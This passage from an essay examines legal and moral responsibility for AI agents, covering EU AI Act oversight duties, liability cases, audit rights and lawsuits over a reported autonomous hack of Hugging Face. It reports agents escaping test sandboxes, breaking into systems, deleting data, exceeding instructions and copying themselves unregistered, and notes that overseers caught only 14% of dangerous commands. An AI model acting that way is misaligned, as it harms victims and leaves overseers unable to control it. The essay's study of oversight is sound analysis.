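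In this case, the problem of many hands arises inside OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Presumably, different people saw some of those signs, approved the reduced safeguards, and decided how closely to watch the tests. Outsiders can hold the company responsible without knowing who they were. Inside the company, though, nobody may have had a clear duty to act, which is the gap in active responsibility that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe.

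### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act tries to settle such duties in advance by dividing them between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. Langer and colleagues include a summary of these duties by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg.

Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. The provider must choose oversight measures that suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. It can build some of these into the system, such as limits on what the system can do, and instruct the deployer to carry out others. The people overseeing the system must be able to intervene, for example by stopping it or overriding its output.

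Under Article 26, the deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. These overseers can be employees who use the system or people from outside the organization. People who use AI privately have no such duty.

These rules cover only high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending, so the shop's migration and the PocketOS database would almost certainly fall outside them. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that the EU agreed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

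### Can a law require what people can't do?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of these algorithms and raised the main objection to them in 2022. Green argued that the evidence shows people are mostly unable to correct an algorithm's errors as the policies expect. As a result, Green argued, the policies do harm by making it acceptable to use flawed systems and by shifting responsibility from the agencies and vendors that chose the systems to the employees who operate them.

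Green wanted institutions to bear the responsibility. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the decision.

Green's objection was about government algorithms, but the evidence on agents fits it too. A testing vendor could train its staff and give them authority to refuse commands, and they could still catch only 14% of the dangerous ones. A deployer that names such a person as its overseer might satisfy the wording of Article 26 while creating a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

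Supporters of the Act can reply that it requires more than having a person watch a screen. Baum and colleagues point out that Article 14 requires that overseers be able to properly understand a system's capacities and limitations and to detect unexpected behaviour. For agents, they argue, this should cover patterns across many actions as well as single errors. If no available design makes that possible, they would postpone deployment instead of lowering the standard. They leave open whether deploying anyway would break the law, which would depend on the case.

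Another defence is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. A person with the authority to stop a system can also hear complaints and, unlike software, can owe an explanation to the person affected. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't answer Green, because a person who can't see what an agent did can't explain it. Lauber-Rönsberg also notes that the Act gives oversight a narrower purpose, which is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

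Green's demand for evidence is compatible with the Act's division of duties. A regulator could treat oversight as effective only if the provider or deployer has tested it, for example by planting errors and counting how many the overseers find. A poor result would count against the companies that designed the arrangement, not the employee who missed the errors.

The rules fit less well when a system has several agents. Suppose an employer uses one agent to collect applications, another to summarise them and a third to rank the candidates, each from a different provider. Each provider can design its own agent so that people can oversee it, but no single provider designed the combination. The ranking may be unfair, for example, because the summaries leave out career breaks.

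The Act also exempts some systems that only perform a preparatory task, but Lauber-Rönsberg lists the interpretation of this exemption as an open question. Collecting and summarising both seem preparatory, although together they may determine who gets an interview. A regulator could avoid this problem by assessing the three agents as one system and assigning the provider's duties to the employer or whoever combined them.

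When agents from two organisations interact, each deployer can assign a competent person to oversee its own agent, and both people can do their jobs well while nobody oversees the exchange between the agents. Reid and colleagues warn that some failures in such exchanges are beyond any single organisation's controls. Article 26 therefore needs a counterpart for whoever sets the rules of the shared environment, such as the operator of an online marketplace.

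### When an agent acts for a company

The law can make a company pay whether or not anybody deserves moral blame, so liability cases can be decided before philosophers agree about the gap. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement discounts. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate the customer, because the chatbot was part of its website.

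California has made the same idea law. Since January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in their defense that the system acted autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

Foreseeability is the law's most direct answer to Matthias. Blycha and colleagues explain that a negligence defendant needs to have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. Agents have already deleted data and exceeded their instructions in well-publicised incidents, so a company that gives an agent access to live data can foresee a deletion, even though nobody can predict which command will cause it. The agent's unpredictability is therefore one of the risks the company has to prepare for.

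Suppliers can be liable too. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a US court let a claim proceed against a company that sells software for screening job applicants, on the basis that it had acted as the employers' agent. New EU rules on defective products, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and hold manufacturers liable without proof of fault. However, the rules compensate only private individuals and exclude data used for professional purposes, so PocketOS could not have used them.

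Two lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack will test how far these principles extend to agents that nobody told to break in. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology alleges that roughly 700 agents took part in the breach. OpenAI considers the lawsuit "completely without merit".

Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face* explains that the nonprofit suing OpenAI relies partly on a Californian law against intentionally accessing computers without permission. The nonprofit's founder argues that the law should still apply when an AI system did the act. But a rule that depends on intent could leave a legal gap, because OpenAI did not intend the break-in and the law does not recognise intentions in software.

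California's attorney general avoided that difficulty. The state's lawsuit of 16 November rests on public nuisance and unfair competition, and focuses on how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. The state wants a court order and penalties of $2,500 per violation. No court has yet ruled on its claims.

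Clear liability helps victims only if somebody can enforce it. Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive said it lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power. If a well-known company lacks the means to pursue an obvious wrongdoer, the shop's customer is unlikely to sue a model developer over one lost parcel.

### Matching blame to control

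One way to allocate liability is to give more of it to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose a hosting company has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of an accidental deletion that costs $100,000. Each customer's expected loss is $1,000 a year. A customer could halve the risk by checking tokens, but that would cost $2,000 a year, four times the $500 it would save. The host could prevent 90% of the losses by delaying every deletion, for $100,000, or $10 per customer.

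Adding the delay saves the host $9 million a year if the host bears the losses, but nothing directly if customers bear them all. Making the host pay for everything would go too far, because customers would have less reason to keep their own backups. A large vendor can also use its contracts to shift the risk back to small customers.

Passi and Singh propose duties on the same principle. The companies that build agents should make it easy to trace a result to the work that produced it, and should give users practical ways to limit an agent before it starts. The organisations that deploy agents should assign oversight only along with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it. Oversight should continue as an agent moves from one person's experiment into the organisation's routine work. The founder of PocketOS, a small company, filled almost all of these roles. Duties on deployers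 can't do much for such a company, so the duties of its suppliers matter more.

They also want deployers to secure audit rights, which means access to the records of an incident, an independent review and a clear procedure for reporting failures. The Hugging Face attack shows why the scope of a review matters. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis covered many of the key events, but if the company missed warning signs weeks earlier, some of the most important human decisions came before the period under review. An audit right should therefore let the reviewer trace an incident's causes back in time.

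Laws can also require companies to report incidents. But California's new law on the most advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report this attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

When a team includes agents from several companies, audit rights would need to cover every company's agents. If the coding agent and the host's agent had deleted the database together, an auditor who could read only one agent's trace could not have determined who was responsible. The companies could agree in advance to keep matching records of each exchange and let the same reviewer read both sets.

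Many organisations also want a named person to be responsible for each agent. Aquino gives the example of an agent that explains a company's parental leave policy, calculates what an employee is entitled to, suggests a plan and files the request. If the agent gets the policy wrong and nobody was named as its owner beforehand, responsibility could lie with human resources, the IT department, the compliance team or whoever runs the leave process.

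Naming someone as responsible does not give them control, however. Kiener's earlier *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether someone can take responsibility for harm caused by AI just by declaring it, much as a person gives consent. Even if this is possible, a manager who makes an employee accept responsibility for an agent that the employee can't inspect or stop has only chosen who will take the blame. Before the developer accepts the role at the shop, she should be able to stop all the workers, read their traces, and refuse a release without being penalised for the delay.

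The shop would also need someone to own the feature as a whole, including what happens between the agents. If one colleague owned the coding worker and another the database worker, both could do their jobs and still miss the mismatch in column names.

Blycha and colleagues propose extending ownership across companies through an independent registry that ties every agent to a legal person, either an individual or a company. Organisations would admit only registered agents, and software would check each action against the legal authority behind it and cut off any agent whose authority had ended. They are advocating their own design, and they list its empirical validation among the open questions. They also acknowledge that participants outside the registry limit what it can do. If an agent copied itself without registering the copy, the copy would have no owner on record, so the scheme would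 depend on other organisations refusing to deal with it.
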